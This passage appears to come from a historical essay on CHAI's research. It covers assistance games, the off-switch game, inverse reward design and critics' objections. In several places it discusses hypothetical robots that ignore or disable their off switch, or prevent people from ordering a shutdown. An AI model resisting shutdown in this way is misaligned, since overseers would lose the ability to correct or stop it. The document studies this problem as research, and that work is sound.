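
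Russell and the center's staff write that the principle behind the obedience paper was "already well-known in application-specific cases". For example, the maker of a partly automated car does not let the driver override the car in every situation. They say the paper made the trade-off between obedience and performance easier to discuss in general terms.

Even in the assistance-game paper, some of the safety concerns are ordinary engineering ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that experienced users will try to teach a learning robot quickly, and so will not demonstrate tasks the way it expects. They add that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs, and cite an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

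The research also did well at robotics conferences, which suggests that it answered at least some questions from within the field. *LESS is More*, the paper on counting similar paths, won the award for best technical paper at the main conference on human-robot interaction in 2020. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* took second place in a competition for "blue sky" ideas at a robotics symposium in 2017.

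Reframing an old problem explains the papers' methods well, but not every problem they chose. A roboticist who wants better demonstrations has no obvious reason to ask whether a robot would disable its own off switch.

### The case for importing

Designers of industrial robots do not expect a robot to have a preference about whether someone presses its emergency stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took seriously the possibility that a robot might. They wrote that switching off an advanced AI might be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go. They also said that the human and the robot in their game could, at the most extreme, represent the whole human race and all AI systems, a broader interpretation than anyone would need to design a better vacuum cleaner.

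The assistance-game paper has a weaker version of the same concern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin and end with Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose. They conclude by recommending that a machine be given no specific purpose in advance and be designed so that it provably arrives at the right one. Abbeel and Ng did not need this principle in 2004 because they wanted a good driving policy. Once the learner had one, it did not matter whether the learner was still uncertain about the reward.

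In the assistance-game paper's experiments, a robot learns from a demonstration and then acts alone. This setup is much closer to Abbeel and Ng's work than the paper's conclusion is. The imported parts are the argument for why this matters and the decision to give the robot the person's reward as its permanent objective.

The methods chosen for comparison also show that the problem was imported. The broken vase in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* is a household problem, but Shah and colleagues compared their robot with methods from AI safety for limiting side effects. Russell and the staff say the result helps explain why leaving things alone is usually fairly safe, without a separate rule in favor of low impact. A penalty for breaking vases would have been enough to protect them, but Shah and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for all the things a designer forgets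 to mention.

The best evidence outside the papers that they imported a new problem is still Hadfield-Menell's own account, in which an adviser's talk about existential risk led to a change of research subject. It covers one person, who was first author of three of the eight papers.

### Writing for the mainstream

Another possibility is that the researchers had a long-term concern and put it in terms that other AI researchers would accept. In that case, the papers' introductions and venues would be poor evidence for either of the other readings, because the researchers could have deliberately made a paper look like ordinary robotics.

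The 2020 progress report provides direct evidence of such a strategy. In it, Russell and the staff write that their approach must become normal in mainstream AI and should not stay within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". They had therefore aimed most of their papers at the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, including NeurIPS, IJCAI, ICLR and the conference on human-robot interaction. They believed these papers had helped make AI safety a respectable field.

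They also had a goal they called "legitimacy building". By saying openly in publications and talks that they wanted to reduce risk, they hoped to make it easier for other AI researchers to join in, publish papers and write proposals. So, as they describe it, they translated the problem without hiding their motive. A single sentence in the assistance-game paper covers both the "long-term implications" of value alignment, with a citation to Bostrom, and its "short-term utility" for making usable AI, so a reader who cared about only one could ignore the other.

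The workshops that Hadfield-Menell organized at machine learning conferences in 2016 and 2017 were called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and one in 2018 was called Aligned AI, which suggests that it became easier to be open about alignment. According to Russell and the staff, Hadfield-Menell was also the first person they knew of to get a faculty job at a major university after giving a job talk about misalignment.

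Russell could also reach the mainstream through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Norvig, which was in use at almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries. The fourth edition, from 2020, describes the risks of fixed objectives and includes most of the center's technical material, so students can now learn about assistance games in the same book as search and logic. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell aimed to place AI safety at the center of the field's intellectual tradition and to start converting AI researchers to a new way of thinking.

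The statement about conferences is weaker evidence of a strategy than it looks. Russell and the staff wrote it four years after the launch, in a document that presented the center's record favorably. Without a strategy, the center's researchers would probably still have published at much the same conferences, because ambitious researchers submit to selective conferences anyway and PhD students need such publications to get jobs.

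The goal of openness also fits some papers badly. Bajcsy and colleagues did not mention catastrophic risk, although a funder concerned with it had helped pay for their work. They were probably interested in robot arms, though they may have been translating that concern so thoroughly that no trace of it was left. Two of the four were at Rice University, outside the center, and an arm that goes back to its old path after every push is a good enough reason to write the paper.

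Translation therefore better explains how Russell and the staff promoted the research than how individual papers came about. It fits the assistance game, where the long-term concern appears in the text, but it explains little about the papers on driving and robot arms.

### What the researchers said they wanted

Russell has been the most explicit of the researchers about machines more capable than people. He and the center's staff describe its aim as reorienting AI research toward systems that people can control even as those systems approach or exceed human-level decision-making. But they also argue that the problem already exists. The programs that choose what people see on social media optimize fixed objectives such as engagement, and they influence what about half the world's population reads and watches every day. In their view, more capable machines would make this same problem worse.

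In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), which followed a Future of Life Institute conference on beneficial AI, Dragan said that roboticists had defined how a robot should move without accounting for people, and had defined learning from demonstration as if people could demonstrate perfectly. Dragan expected to see the same mistake more and more in AI as a whole. On this account, robotics had found early a problem that the rest of AI was about to face, rather than importing one.

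But in the same interview, Dragan also said that if designers required a robot to turn off whenever people told it to, a sufficiently intelligent robot might find a way to stop them from telling it. She admitted that this sounded "far off and abstract", but compared it to a problem that already came up every so often, when people wrote down one constraint but meant something more general. She expected robots to optimize whatever people told them to, not to revolt.

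The Future of Life Institute profile in which Dragan doubts that general AI will come soon is undated. It must be later than Conn's interview, because it lists Dragan as an associate professor and the interview says assistant professor. So Dragan had already thought about shutdown when expressing these doubts, and could take the imported argument seriously while expecting the machines it concerned to be a long way off. The profile also lists "value alignment or preference learning" as one research interest, as if the two terms meant much the same thing.

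Both statements appeared on the website of an organization concerned with catastrophic risk, and in the profile the researcher was answering a question about why they care about existential safety. People tend to emphasize what interests the questioner, but Dragan still brought the subject back to robots and their users.

Fisac expected near-term work to help with long-term problems. A CHAI profile reports his hope that safe robots will give insight into advanced AI, and mentions his research on machines that treat their own models as fallible. Overconfidence may lead a drone to hit a pedestrian whose path it predicted wrongly, or a robot in the off-switch game to ignore the switch because it has misjudged what its user wants. Fisac could work on the drone problem for its own sake and still reasonably think that it would help with the off-switch problem.

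Russell, Dragan and Fisac could agree on the mathematics without agreeing about the future. Russell could see a robot that learns from correction as a step toward controlling superhuman machines, Dragan as a repair to a bad definition, and Fisac as safety engineering that might have wider uses. This helps explain why the papers have very similar equations despite their different introductions, and why it is risky to infer a researcher's motive from the method.

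### The complaint that it was ordinary preference learning

A skeptic in robotics or machine learning could say that the center gave preference learning a new name. Much of the evidence for this comes from the researchers themselves. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call treating human behavior as evidence about a reward "far from new". They list earlier work that used demonstrations, the signals people send when steering a robot, and answers to comparisons. Some NIPS referees had also found the theory in the assistance-game paper straightforward.

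The center's classification of its own work strengthens the complaint. Russell and the staff describe four papers from 2018 to 2020 as first attempts at assistance games with actual humans. One of them, the paper on learning people's biases, used only simulated demonstrators. In another, *LESS is More*, people chose or demonstrated paths, and the robot inferred their preferences without helping them with anything. Both papers are useful for building assistance games, but calling them assistance games with people is a stretch.

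Russell and the staff also say that their model is strictly more general than the standard one, and that many problems studied by other safety groups fit within it. That generality is a mathematical strength, but if nearly any interaction between a person and a machine counts as an assistance game, readers can learn little from the label about where a paper's ideas came from.

There are good replies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that each kind of evidence, even a written reward function, needs its own account of how it was produced. In practice, this gave the robot in Lavaland a reason to distrust the weight its reward function put on lava.

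A general formulation can also show how existing methods are related. Losey and colleagues point out that if their robot arm never updates its objective, it behaves as it would under ordinary impedance control. If it changes its path after a push but keeps the old objective, it is following another known method. In simulations, their quick learning rule beat both methods and did almost as well as a fuller solution that was too slow for a real arm. An engineer can use that comparison to decide how much to simplify.

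The complaint that the papers relabeled IRL is fair about the update rules but much less fair about the theory. Standard IRL assumes an expert demonstration, so relabeling it could not have produced the result that such a demonstration may be the wrong thing to show a robot.

### The complaint that it avoided the hard parts

Critics in AI safety had nearly the opposite objection, that the center had taken the right problem and solved an easy version of it. Yudkowsky argued that a robot's uncertainty stops protecting people once the robot has learned all it can. Carey argued that one programming error could undo the protection, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people's behavior alone is not enough to determine what they want. In each case, the Berkeley model assumes a solution to what the critics considered the main difficulty.

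Russell and the staff conceded a good deal of this. They called the off-switch game a partial solution because it can fail if the system starts with the wrong beliefs. They claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and had made it easier to discuss by showing which assumptions matter. Later research supports the second claim. Carey changed the assumption about the robot's beliefs, Garber and colleagues changed the one about what the person knows, and both got precise results because the model they started from was precise.

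A footnote in the off-switch paper also bears on Yudkowsky's objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack some crucial fact about the world. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has learned that its owner wants the nursery cleaned except when the baby is asleep. It has nothing more to learn about the owner's preferences, but if it does not know that the baby has just fallen asleep, it still has a reason to stop when the owner reaches for the switch. This reply works well for household robots but is less reassuring about a machine that knows more than its owner about nearly everything, which is the case the critics had in mind.

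Russell and the staff wrote in 2020 that they were only in the first phase of making the model practical. Their plans included real people, groups of people, several AI systems at once, and embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. This list overlaps a good deal with what the critics said was missing, but the two sides disagreed about whether assistance games were a sound base for that work.

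The center had already started on some of these problems, including how a machine should act for several people who disagree about the facts. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that, under certain conditions, a fair compromise gives each person's interests a fixed weight. Desai, Critch and Russell extended this in 2018 to people with different beliefs, and found that the weights should shift toward those whose predictions come true. Suppose two owners start with equal weights, and one puts the chance of rain at 80% while the other puts it at 20%. If it rains, the machine multiplies each weight by the probability that owner gave to rain, so the first owner counts four times as much as the second. Both can accept this in advance because each expects to be right.

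In another paper, from 2019, Critch studied two programs that can each verify how the other will behave. Each will cooperate if it knows the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. Critch proved that, even with limited computing power, they can still settle on cooperation.

Neither result builds on earlier work in robotics. Critch, who worked on both, had come to the center from MIRI, where the research on cooperating programs began.
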